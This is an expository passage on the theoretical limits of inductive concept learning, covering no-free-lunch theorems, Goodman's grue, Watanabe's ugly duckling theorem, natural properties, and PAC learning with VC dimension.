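Allowing mistakes raises the number of concepts a learner can learn, because each answer is then also acceptable for concepts close to it. If the learner may be wrong about one of the six unlabelled objects, each answer covers seven concepts, and the total rises to at most 28. In larger domains, the proportion of concepts that can be learned soon becomes negligible. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 1,048,576 possible objects, and from 1,000 labelled objects a learner can identify at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ concepts.

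In *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, Dietterich (1989) used counting arguments to prove an upper bound on how many concepts a learner can reliably learn from m examples. He also tested three algorithms on concepts over three yes-or-no attributes, a domain the size of the eight-object world. One algorithm looked for the most specific conjunction, one built decision trees and one trained a neural network. All three did very poorly. With few examples, no algorithm could have learned most of the concepts, though a different one might have learned a different selection.

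If the domain is infinite, most concepts cannot be conveyed by a finite sample of any size. Suppose the domain is *countable*, meaning that we can list its members one after another, as we can with the whole numbers. We can then list all the finite samples too. If a learner always answers the same sample with the same concept, we can also list its answers as c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. Now define a concept that includes the nth member of the domain exactly when cₙ excludes it. This concept differs from every answer on the list, so no finite sample conveys it to this learner.

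This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that no list can contain all the subsets of the whole numbers. So under any fixed way of reading samples, almost all concepts have no finite specification. Two people could agree that the sample "1: yes" stands for one of the missing concepts, but they would first have to identify that concept some other way. Definitions in words have the same limit, because there are only countably many finite texts.

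Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that, when every case in the domain eventually appears with its label, some learner will eventually settle on the target, whichever member of the class it is, if and only if the class is countable. For a countable class, the learner lists the concepts and always names the first one that fits the examples seen so far.

A learner can be right without having ruled out the alternatives. Suppose the candidates are the empty concept and every concept containing exactly one whole number, and the target is the empty one. A learner that lists the empty concept first will name it from the start and never change its answer. But however many numbers it sees labelled "no", infinitely many one-number concepts still fit. The learner is right because of the order of its list, which it chose before it saw any examples.

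### A bad target for every learner

None of these counts gives the error of a learner that is allowed occasional mistakes. The *no-free-lunch theorem* in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) gives a lower bound on that error when the sample size m is at most half the size of the domain. For every such learner, some target concept and distribution over the domain make its error at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Suzuki and Wang restate the theorem in *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025).

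The proof uses Mitchell's pairing. Suppose the examples are drawn from only 2m members of the domain, each with equal probability. A sample of m draws covers at most half of these members, so at least half of the probability lies on unseen cases. The 2m members can be labelled in 2²ᵐ ways. For any unseen case, half of the labellings that fit the sample contradict the learner's guess. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen cases, so its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must then give an expected error of at least 1/4, and that labelling is the bad target.

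Since the expected error is at least 1/4, the error must reach 1/8 in at least one sample in seven. If it did so in fewer, then even if the error were 1 in all of those samples, the average would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

In the eight-object world, four random draws miss any given object with probability (7/8)⁴, or about 0.59. The average error over all 256 targets is half that, about 0.29, so every learner has at least that much error on some target. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) follows the same proof but states the result with 1/10 in place of both 1/8 and 1/7. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the bound for three or more labels. With 19 labels, the expected error on the worst target is at least 9/19, or about 0.47.

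The bad target depends on the learner. Another learner that always outputs that target, without looking at any examples, has no error on it. The proof needs only 2m points that the class can label in every possible way, so it also applies to any class whose VC dimension is at least 2m.

### Averages over every target

The term "no free lunch" is older than the textbook theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that David Wolpert, who published the first such theorems in the 1990s, credits the name to Haussler. They count Satosi Watanabe's 1969 "ugly duckling theorem", which concerns similarity, among the precursors.

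Wolpert's theorems show that all learners have the same average error on cases outside the sample when every target gets equal weight. With two labels in the eight-object world, a learner's guesses about the six unseen objects are all correct for 1 of the 64 remaining targets. They contain one mistake for 6 targets, two for 15, three for 20, four for 15, five for 6 and six for 1. These counts are the same whether the learner labels the unseen objects according to "red" or gives each one the opposite label.

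Adjusting predictions as results come in doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each day's result from the days before. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three and three in the last.

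The textbook theorem guarantees only that every learner does badly on some target, not that all learners are equal. It counts errors over the entire domain, including cases the learner has seen. Its proof averages over targets to show that a bad one exists, so the conclusion holds however likely the various targets are. Wolpert's result that learners tie holds only for certain weightings of the targets.

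Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, to illustrate the tie. A scientist hides part of the sample, trains each algorithm on the rest and picks the one that does best on the hidden part. A second scientist follows the same procedure but picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all targets with equal weight, the two scientists do equally well on unseen cases. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to construct targets on which the second scientist wins, and hard to imagine anyone preferring the second method. In his view, scientists who trust cross-validation share an assumption about which targets come up, and nobody has managed to state it formally.

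### Is equal weighting neutral?

The pairing argument shows that a sample implies no label for an unseen case, however likely the various concepts are. To conclude that each label has a probability of 1/2, we must also assume that all the remaining concepts are equally likely. This strong assumption rules out learning, because it means that no label we have seen could change the odds for the next case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this objection to Rao and colleagues in 1995, and a version of it to George Boole, who wrote in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag.

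There is more than one way to spread weight evenly to express ignorance about which concept is correct. We could give each of the 256 concepts the same weight, or we could give each possible size, from no objects to all eight, the same weight and split it equally among the concepts of that size. Suppose the first two objects are both labelled "yes". The chance that the next object is also a "yes" is 1/2 if each concept has equal weight and 3/4 if each size does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians have long since abandoned the idea that logic singles out the uniform distribution as the right one.

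Wolpert replies that his theorems aren't an argument for equal weights. He uses them to compare algorithms, and concludes that a learner does well only to the extent that it suits the targets that actually come up. He adds that observing that the real world is uneven isn't enough, because it has to be uneven in a way that favours that learner.

He is right about this. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also notes that learners can tie under some uneven distributions. For example, suppose that only the 128 concepts with an even number of members can occur in the eight-object world, and that all 128 are equally likely. This rules out half of all concepts, but as long as two or more objects are unlabelled, each unlabelled object is still as likely to be in the concept as out of it.

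Wolpert has also argued that uniform weights are typical, since learners tie again if we average over all possible weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average gives equal weight to every weighting, which needs a defence just as much. They think Wolpert must justify the weights behind his claim that all algorithms are equivalent. Their argument is stronger here, because his claim doesn't follow without those weights.

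It is hard to dispute the more modest claim that no learner relying on data alone succeeds in every situation where some learner would. Hilary Putnam gave a proof of this kind in 1963 for learners that predict the next term in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. If each term is the digit the learner did not predict, the learner is always wrong. But anyone can compute the sequence by running the learner's program, so another program predicts it perfectly.

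### Guarantees relative to a class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a learning method can be justified even though every learner fails somewhere, because the theorems apply only to procedures that take in nothing but data. Many standard methods also require the user to supply a hypothesis class, or some other statement of what the target might be. For example, "Name the concept in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample" is incomplete until someone specifies the class.

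A method of this type can have a guarantee relative to the class. For many classes, learning theory shows that with enough examples, the concept with the fewest mistakes on the sample will do nearly as well on new cases as the best concept in the class. There is no such result for choosing the concept with the most mistakes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation against its opposite in the same way.

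Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that all reasoning from past to future assumes that nature is uniform, and that we can't support this assumption by experience without arguing in a circle. The philosopher Elliott Sober found a gap in the argument: every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A botanist who generalises about leaf shape relies on facts about plants, not on a principle about the whole universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald adopt this local view but admit that it leaves a regress, since the facts about plants need support as well.

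Their reply explains how learning theory can be sound even though the no-free-lunch theorems are true, but it gives no reason to believe that the target is in the class or close to it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) accepts the same limit, since it holds that algorithms can be justified relative to a class but that no class has an absolute justification.

Wolpert also objects that these guarantees typically fix the target and average over the samples the learner might have received, whereas a real learner knows its sample but not the target. The guarantees also usually count errors over the whole domain, including cases the learner has already seen. According to Wolpert, turning such a guarantee into a claim about unseen cases, given the sample in hand, requires an assumption about which targets are likely.

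### When a few cases make up most of the domain

The textbook theorem's proof spreads the probability evenly over 2m cases, but real data are seldom so even. Suzuki and Wang measure unevenness with *Rényi entropy*, H. The quantity eᴴ acts as an effective number of cases. If N cases are equally likely, eᴴ is N. If a few cases account for nearly all the probability, eᴴ can be much smaller than the number of possible cases.

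They prove a bound on the gap between a learner's error on its sample and its error on new draws, for any deterministic learner that ignores the order of its examples. The gap becomes small once the sample is large enough relative to eᴴ, no matter how big the hypothesis class is. They also prove a matching no-free-lunch theorem. If we know only that eᴴ is at most 2n₀, then for any learner with n₀ or fewer examples there is still a target it learns badly, with the same constants as before. To prove this, they apply the older theorem to a distribution that makes 2n₀ cases equally likely and gives all others zero probability.

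The positive result allows the class to contain every concept, but it doesn't get around Mitchell's argument, because the learner can succeed by having already seen most of the cases that come up. If the large red round object and the large blue round one make up 99% of all cases, a learner that has seen only those two and stored their labels has an error of at most 1%, however it labels the other six objects. When N cases are equally likely, Suzuki and Wang's theorem requires more than N examples, which leave few cases unseen. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that estimating the entropy of real data would take at least as many examples as learning, so their theorem can't explain why existing systems work.

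### Three concepts and a bad order

Even when a class is very small, a learner may be unable to identify the target concept if the examples come from the wrong part of the domain. Yang and colleagues consider an infinite domain whose members arrive with their labels in some order, and a learner that must identify the target exactly. They prove that for any class of more than two concepts and any number M, there is an order in which no learner can identify every possible target from the first M examples.

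The proof needs only three concepts from the class. Each concept labels every case yes or no, so for any given case at least two of the three give the same label. There are infinitely many cases but only three pairs of concepts, so some pair must agree on infinitely many cases. If M of those cases come first, the learner receives the same sample whichever of the two concepts is the target, and any answer it gives is wrong for at least one of them.

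Suppose the candidates are "even number", "multiple of four" and "every whole number". If the first million examples are odd numbers, the first label can rule out "every whole number", but the million labels together can't separate the other two. A label for 6 would separate them, because 6 is even but not a multiple of four. If the only candidates were "even" and "odd", any single label would be enough, because every whole number belongs to exactly one of them.

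In Yang and colleagues' setting, every case turns up eventually, so a bad order can only delay a learner with three candidates. If some cases never turn up, the learner may never identify the concept. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, describe a class in which each concept contains every natural number except one. The learner sees only positive examples. If the missing number is odd and all the examples are even, the learner can never work out which number is missing. It can still produce new members of the concept by always naming a number larger than any so far, since it will then name the missing one at most once. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, some algorithm eventually produces only correct new members, even if it sees just an infinite part of the target.

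Yang and colleagues relate their result to systems that learn addition from five-digit numbers and then fail on six-digit ones. A guarantee that a system will generalise from short inputs to long ones holds only for that division of the domain. It doesn't extend to generalising from easy theorems to hard ones, even if the hypothesis class is the same. They conclude that a guarantee has to include both the candidate concepts and an account of what makes the cases a learner has seen informative about the ones it hasn't.

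## Which similarities and predicates may count

People who can't define a concept often point to some examples and say that it covers whatever resembles them in the right way. In *nearest-neighbour classification*, a learner applies this idea by storing its labelled examples and giving each new case the label of the most similar example. But someone has to supply a measure of similarity first, and for every concept that fits the examples, there is a measure that makes the method produce that concept.

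To prove this, suppose the sample has one positive example, p, and one negative example, n. Let C be any concept that includes p and excludes n. Let the distance between two different objects be 1 if C includes both or neither, and 2 if C includes only one. The distance from an object to itself is 0.

- Any other member of C is at distance 1 from p and 2 from n, so the learner labels it yes.
- Any other non-member is at distance 2 from p and 1 from n, so the learner labels it no.
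- p and n are each closest to themselves, so they keep their own labels.

The learner's answer is therefore exactly C. The measure also meets the usual requirements for a distance, since it is the same in both directions and a detour through a third object is never shorter than the direct route, because even the shortest detour is 1 + 1 = 2. The construction works in infinite domains and with larger samples, as long as the sample has at least one example of each kind. In the eight-object world, such a measure exists for each of the 64 concepts that fit "large red round: yes" and "large blue round: no".

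The sample doesn't determine which measure to use, since all of these measures classify both examples correctly. Using C to build the measure may seem unfair, because a learner that had to pick its measure before seeing any labels couldn't do that, but such a learner would still have to pick one.

Suppose instead that the learner must measure the distance between two objects by adding up the weights of the attributes on which they differ, where the weights can be any positive numbers. The two examples differ only in colour, so a new object's size and shape add the same amount to its distance from each, and only its colour matters. Every choice of weights therefore produces the concept "red", and the two labels determine the other six.

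With other examples, the weights can affect which concept the learner chooses. When the large red round object is positive and the large blue square one is negative, the learner chooses "red" if colour has more weight than shape, and "round" if shape has more.

An *admissible relation* is a similarity, feature or rule that the learner may use to extend a label from an example to a new case. The two labels gave no information about the other objects when every measure was admissible. They became informative once we restricted the measures to size, colour and shape, and that restriction did not come from the examples.

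### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe's *ugly duckling theorem* shows that if we allow every predicate, every pair of distinct objects has the same number of predicates in common. A predicate here is a yes-or-no description, and two predicates count as one if they apply to exactly the same objects, so each predicate corresponds to one concept. Two peas in a pod therefore share as many predicates as a raven and a writing desk, and counting shared predicates can't measure similarity unless we choose which ones to count.

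In a domain of n objects, a predicate either applies or doesn't apply to each object, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. Any two objects a and b share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because a predicate that applies to both may or may not apply to each of the other n − 2 objects. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² predicates apply to a but not b, 2ⁿ⁻² to b but not a, and 2ⁿ⁻² to neither. These counts are the same for every pair of objects.

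In the eight-object world, any two objects share 2⁶ = 64 of the 256 predicates. The large red round object shares 64 with the large red square one, including "large" and "red". It also shares 64 with the small blue square one, including "red and round, or blue and square", although the two differ in size, colour and shape.

Mitchell's even split applies to a learner that has seen only "large red round: yes". Each other object belongs to 64 of the 128 remaining concepts, so the learner has no reason to extend the label to one object before another.

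Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, divides the number of predicates that two things share by the number that apply to at least one of them. The result is one third for every pair in every finite domain (64/192 in the eight-object world). On this measure, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans, which is how Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem got its name.

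The philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), a French translation of his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", gives a version that uses classes of things instead of predicates. If the universe contained only three things, any two of them would share exactly two classes, the class of those two and the class of all three.

The counts do differ if we limit the predicates. Among the 28 conjunctions of size, colour and shape, the large red round object shares four with the large red square one: "large", "red", "large and red" and "every object". It shares only "every object" with the small blue square one. This matches most people's judgement of which pair is more alike, but the result depends on our choice of which predicates to count.

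### Grue, and a second language for the eight objects

Goodman's best-known puzzle uses a predicate he invented. An object is *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The first implies that emeralds first observed after t will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

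We can build a similar predicate in the eight-object world. Call an object *rue* if it is red and round or blue and square, and *bled* if it is blue and round or red and square. Every object is one or the other, so we can describe all eight by size, shape and whether they are rue or bled, without losing any information. The small blue square object, for example, becomes the small rue square one. Being round corresponds to being observed before t. Both labelled examples are round, so each is rue exactly when it is red.

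Another learner uses only conjunctions of these new attributes. It has 28 concepts, as many as the learner that used colour. It receives the same two objects with the same labels, but describes them as "large rue round: yes" and "large bled round: no". Four conjunctions fit: "rue", "large and rue", "rue and round" and "large, rue and round". All four exclude every bled object, but they disagree about the rue objects that the learner hasn't seen.

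| Unlabelled object | Conjunctions that use colour | Conjunctions that use rue and bled |
|---|---|---|
| large red square | open | no |
| small red square | open | no |
| large blue square | no | open |
| small blue square | no | open |
| small red round | open | open |
| small blue round | no | no |

The first learner rules out the blue squares and leaves the red ones open, and the second does the reverse. If the target is "red", the second learner wrongly rules out both red squares. It can discover the error only if it sees one of them labelled yes, because then no conjunction in its class fits the sample. Likewise, if the target is "rue", a blue square labelled yes leaves the first learner with no conjunction that fits.

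A cautious learner might allow both sets of conjunctions. Four concepts in each language fit the sample, and two of them are the same in both, so six fit in total. The only unlabelled object these six agree on is the small blue round one, which they all exclude. If the learner also allows conjunctions that replace colour with "red and large, or blue and small", two more concepts fit, and both include that object. These eight of the 64 concepts that fit the two examples are enough to leave every unlabelled object undecided.

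Whether a concept looks simple depends on the language we start with. Our definition of "rue" contains an "or", but a speaker who grew up with "rue" and "bled" would define "red" as "rue and round, or bled and square". The "or" is therefore not a good reason to dismiss "rue". Green has a similar definition in terms of grue and *bleen*, which covers blue things observed before t and green things not observed before t.

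Similarity also depends on the language. When we count conjunctions that use colour, the large red round object shares four with the large red square one and two with the large blue square one. When we use rue and bled instead of colour, the counts are reversed. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of one kind of relativity, which he traces to logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

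Some philosophers try to choose between "green" and "grue" with a counterfactual. If nobody had observed a given emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue, since an unobserved green thing isn't grue. A speaker who uses "grue" as a basic term could insist that the emerald would still have been grue, and therefore blue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* distinguishes two versions of this challenge and argues that both fail. Even if that is right, the counterfactual argument relies on a belief about how emeralds would have turned out in other circumstances, which a list of observed emeralds doesn't contain.

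### Predicates with a record

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. A predicate becomes entrenched when people repeatedly use it to generalise from observed cases to new ones. People have long used "green" this way and almost never "grue", so when the two conflict, we should generalise with "green". New scientific terms have no such history, but Goodman let them inherit some entrenchment from related terms.

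This rule gives a definite answer without requiring anyone to show that green is simpler than grue. However, it relies on a record of past use, which doesn't show that green predicted better than grue. Whenever someone correctly predicted before t that the next emerald would be green, predicting that it would be grue would also have been correct. Similarly, a learner in the eight-object world that had met only round objects could have used "rue" in place of "red" every time without making any more mistakes.

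If our ancestors had spoken of grue and bleen, the same rule would tell us to expect blue emeralds after t. Goodman held that a category is right because it is entrenched, and he didn't think the riddle required explaining why some categories had become entrenched. His view makes sense as a description of accepted practice, but it gives no independent reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

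Critics have also questioned whether the rule picks out the right predicates even by its own standards. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022), a 1965 article that its publisher later put online, gives counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to parts of it.

### Innate similarity

A person can see at a glance that something is red, but must also check its shape to tell whether it is rue. This difference depends on human eyes and brains, since a creature with other senses might detect rue directly. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, bases his answer on differences of this sort. He connects grue to a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is a non-black non-raven, should support it too.

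Quine answers that a predicate supports generalisations only if it applies to all and only the things of some kind. Ravens form a kind whose complement, the non-ravens, is not a kind. Similarly, the class of conjunctions in the eight-object world contains "red and round" but not its complement. The complement has six members, while every conjunction has zero, one, two, four or eight.

According to Quine, we are born with a sense of which things belong together. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The encyclopedia entry *Natural kind* quotes him as saying that, without some prior spacing of qualities, "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different". This is the conclusion of the ugly duckling theorem, and Quine avoids it by assuming that the animal has a standard of similarity before it learns anything.

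Quine suggests that natural selection produced this sense of similarity, insofar as it fits regularities in nature (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). He adds that it changes as a person grows up and that standards based on scientific theory eventually take over.

Selection can explain why an animal's sense of similarity suited its ancestors' environments. But selection can't favour one standard of similarity over another until the two disagree, as with the imaginary creatures that Ebtekar and colleagues described. Creatures that generalised with "grue" would therefore have survived just as well up to time t. Anyone who finds it absurd that evolution might have produced such creatures already assumes that some predicates suit nature better than others.

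Quine knew that he was using Darwin's theory, itself a product of induction, to support induction, and the circularity didn't trouble him. He wanted to explain from within science why our inductions succeed, and the circularity is harmless for that purpose. It would matter to someone who had no sense of similarity yet and wanted a reason to adopt ours.

Quine points out that defining similarity as having properties in common only shifts the question to what counts as a property. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, distinguishes philosophical problems that artificial intelligence must solve from those it must evade, and suggests that Quine's problem is one to evade.

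### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the distinction between green and grue lies in the world itself. In his *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), any class of actual or merely possible things is a property, however miscellaneous the class. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or completely unlike. Lewis therefore singles out a minority of *natural* properties. Sharing these makes things resemble each other, and they account for what things can cause.

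One way to pick out this minority is to adopt David Armstrong's theory of *universals*, features that are literally present in each thing that has them. The theory includes only the universals needed to explain resemblances and causal powers, so Lewis expects it to exclude "not golden", "golden or wooden" and "grue". Another way is to leave naturalness undefined and treat it as a basic fact about certain classes.

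Lewis also considers taking resemblance as basic and defining natural properties from it, but resemblance between pairs of things isn't enough. Goodman imagines three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Lewis instead considers a relation between two groups of things, which holds when the members of one group resemble each other and do not resemble any member of the other in the same way.

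The two groups in this relation correspond to the positive and negative examples in a sample. Lewis wants the relation to hold exactly when some perfectly natural property belongs to everything in the first group and nothing in the second. In concept-learning terms, it holds exactly when the class of perfectly natural properties contains a concept consistent with the sample. Anyone who takes this relation as basic therefore builds the hypothesis class into it.

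Lewis's proposal would explain why we are right to expect green emeralds, if green is more natural than grue. But a learner can apply the proposal only if it knows which properties are natural, and labelled examples don't show this. Someone who generalised with "grue" could accept everything Lewis says about natural properties and believe that grue is one of them.

The properties Lewis considers most natural may also be of little use for everyday concepts. His examples, such as the masses and charges of particles, come from fundamental physics, and Blumson objects that ordinary things don't typically resemble each other in these respects. Lewis thinks it unlikely that there is a genuine universal for red. He allows properties to be natural to different degrees, so "red" could still be more natural than "rue". But then a learner needs a ranking of everyday properties, which physics doesn't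 directly provide.

Some philosophers would also prefer to do without perfectly natural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* aims to revise Lewis's accounts of several other topics so that they no longer require such properties.

### Can logic select the predicates?

Blumson examines several ways of avoiding Watanabe's conclusion, including attempts to state in logical terms which predicates correspond to real properties. Many writers attribute the problem to infinity, because any two things share infinitely many predicates and a ratio of infinite numbers is undefined. Blumson replies that the result is absurd even with finitely many predicates, because every pair still has the same degree of resemblance.

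Another option is to recognise fewer properties by counting a predicate only if something satisfies it. Suppose the two small square objects didn't exist. We would then drop the four predicates that apply to no other object, including the one that applies to nothing at all, and have 252 left. But any two existing objects would still share 64 predicates, and their degree of resemblance would still be one third.

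At the other extreme, we might count only the most specific predicates, such as "large, red and round". Each of the eight objects then has one property that no other object has, so the degree of resemblance between any two objects is zero.

Armstrong takes a position in between. He rejects properties formed with "not" or "or", but accepts the conjunction of any two properties that a single thing has. Blumson uses a proof by John Bacon to show that this leaves each thing with at most one property. Suppose "red" and "round" are both properties of some object. Then "red and round" is a property too. But "red" applies to exactly the same things as "red, or red and round", which combines two properties with "or", so "red" can't be a property. This contradiction is avoided only if "red", "round" and "red and round" are the same property. Any two different objects therefore have nothing in common.

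The class of 28 conjunctions of size, colour and shape avoids this result because it includes "red" whether or not anyone can rewrite "red" with an "or". The class gives different pairs different degrees of resemblance. However, it depends on a list of attributes that someone wrote down, and the rue-and-bled class has the same logical structure.

Blumson favours keeping all the predicates and giving them different weights. This is at least as flexible as recognising fewer properties, since a weight of 0 has the same effect as leaving a predicate out. He defines a predicate's weight as 1 minus its *peculiarity*, which ranges from 0 to 1. A predicate that applies to everything has a peculiarity of 1 and so a weight of 0, which means that sharing it doesn't make two things more alike.

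Blumson requires that, when two predicates can't apply to the same thing, joining them with "or" gives a peculiarity at least as great as the sum of theirs. The two amounts can't always be equal, as they are for probability, because if "red" and "green" each had a peculiarity of zero, "red or green" would have zero too, even though red and green things are a varied group. The requirement implies that "red and round" has at least as much weight as "red", and that "red or green" has no more weight than "red".

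These conditions still don't favour "red" over "rue". We can take any set of weights that meets them and swap the red squares with the blue squares of the same size in every predicate. The new weights also meet the conditions, but "rue" has the weight that "red" had. Blumson leaves open whether the weights measure importance to a person, as Goodman thought, or naturalness, as Lewis did. Once someone supplies the weights, Blumson's method calculates resemblance precisely, which the other options don't do.

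Infinite sets of properties remain difficult even when the properties are weighted. A two-kilogram object should resemble a three-kilogram one more than a ten-kilogram one, perhaps because the first two both weigh between one and four kilograms. If that property has a positive weight, so does "between one and 3.5 kilograms", and so do infinitely many narrower ranges that include both objects. The weights of the shared properties then have an infinite sum, and the ratio meant to measure resemblance is undefined.

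### Choosing the respects

In everyday conversation, we often don't need a general theory of resemblance because we say in what respect two things are alike. In Goodman's example, people at an airport check-in would group the same bags differently because they attend to different properties. A bystander may notice the bags' shape, colour and material, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going.

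Goodman argues that once we have named the respect in which things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. To call two bags similar in weighing 20 kilograms is just to say that both weigh 20 kilograms. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) argue in *Respects for Similarity* that if limits on predicates are what stop similarity from being arbitrary, then a theory of how people form categories should base its explanation on those limits. Fixing the respects replaces the choice of a similarity measure with the choice of a list of predicates, which still has to be explained.

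A defender of similarity could point out that people's similarity ratings agree fairly well and help to predict how they will categorise things. Medin and colleagues reply on the critics' behalf that researchers and their subjects may find the same features natural. If they do, an experiment on shapes and colours won't reveal that shared assumption.

Medin and colleagues nevertheless think similarity can survive this criticism. They argue that the respects in which people compare things change systematically with the situation, and that comparing two things itself helps determine which respects matter. In a study they cite, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the researcher mentioned pets. In another, an experimenter showed young children an object and asked them to find "another one" or "another wug". The children who heard the made-up noun relied more on shape and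 less on size or texture.

The children received one positive example in each case, but the noun helped show them how to generalise from it. If the experimenter also meant the word to apply to things of that shape, they were right to generalise by shape. A teacher and a learner can succeed in this way because the teacher chooses the target and both favour the same similarities, wherever that preference comes from. But no teacher chose the colours of emeralds to suit human expectations, so the next emerald may not be green even if everyone agrees that green emeralds resemble each other more than grue ones do.

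## How restricting the class makes finitely many examples enough

Suppose a learner has settled which predicates are allowed, and the resulting class contains its target. Its examples will usually leave several concepts in the version space, as Aldo's four days left six. That need not matter if the learner only has to be *probably approximately correct* (PAC), because it has seen enough examples once every concept that still fits them is nearly right.

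The examples must be independent random draws from a distribution over the domain that the learner doesn't know, and later cases must come from the same distribution. A class is *PAC learnable* if, for every permitted error ε and failure probability δ above zero, a single finite number of examples is enough for every target concept in the class and every distribution. For example, if ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must, in at least 95% of samples, end up with a concept that mislabels at most 10% of new cases.

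### Finite classes

Call a concept *bad* if its error is greater than ε. Each random example contradicts a given bad concept with probability greater than ε, so the concept survives m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the class H contains |H| concepts, at most |H| of them are bad. The chance that at least one bad concept survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting that equal to δ and solving for m gives a sufficient number of examples:

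m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* credit this bound to Haussler, who published it in 1988. With that many examples, the version space contains no bad concepts, except in a fraction δ of samples, so the learner can pick any consistent concept.

Suppose a spam filter describes each message by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it has an attachment, and considers only conjunctions. Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050 possible concepts, including the one that contains no messages. If one of these concepts is correct, 10 × (ln 59,050 + ln(1/0.05)) ≈ 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 140, randomly drawn examples are enough to ensure with 95% probability that any conjunction that fits them all misclassifies at most 10% of messages. Those examples cover fewer than one in seven of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible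 kinds of message.

The bound grows with the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the class adds only seven examples. Twenty features give more than a million kinds of message and about 3.5 billion conjunctions, but 250 examples are enough.

If the filter with ten features allows all 2¹⁰²⁴ concepts instead, the same formula gives 7,128 examples, about seven times the 1,024 kinds of message. If all kinds were equally common, the sample would include nearly every one, and the filter would mostly look up stored labels.

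### An uncountable class that needs 29 examples

The formula doesn't help when the class is infinite, because ln |H| is then infinite too. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* raises this problem and points out that some infinite classes are still learnable. The swimmer's cut-off temperatures are one such class. There are uncountably many of them, so they can't be put in a list.

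Let the learner guess that the cut-off is the coolest temperature labelled "warm enough". This guess is never below the true cut-off, so the learner is wrong only about temperatures between the two. Now mark off a strip of temperatures that starts at the true cut-off and extends upwards until it contains 10% of the probability. If at least one example falls in the strip, the guess is in the strip too, and the error is at most 10%. (If less than 10% of the probability lies above the cut-off, the error can't exceed 10% anyway.)

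A single random example misses the strip with probability 0.9, and m examples all miss it with probability 0.9ᵐ. This is 0.052 for 28 examples and 0.047 for 29, so 29 are enough to bring it below 0.05. Using e^(−0.1m) in place of 0.9ᵐ gives 30. A learner that puts the cut-off somewhere else in the gap could be wrong on either side, so we need a second strip below the true cut-off. The chance of failure is then at most 2 × 0.9ᵐ, and 36 examples are enough.

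The strip argument also works in two dimensions. Suppose a plant thrives within a range of temperatures and a range of humidities, so the target is an upright rectangle on a chart of the two. The learner chooses the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. Its errors all lie between the edges of this rectangle and those of the true one, so we place a strip with 2.5% of the probability just inside each edge of the true rectangle. The chance that m examples miss at least one strip is at most 4 × 0.975ᵐ, which falls below 5% at 174 examples.

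The swimmer's 29 examples still leave infinitely many cut-offs in the version space, but the learner's choice among them is probably accurate enough.

### Counting labellings instead of concepts

If a swimmer tries m different temperatures, the cut-offs can label them in only m + 1 ways, because the labelling depends only on how many of the temperatures lie below the cut-off. For 29 temperatures, there are 30 such labellings out of 2²⁹ (more than 500 million) conceivable ones. A class's *growth function* gives, for each m, the largest number of different labellings its concepts can produce on any set of m points.

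A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some concept in the class produces it. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, the dimension is infinite. To prove that the dimension is d, we show that the class shatters some set of d points but no set of d + 1 points.

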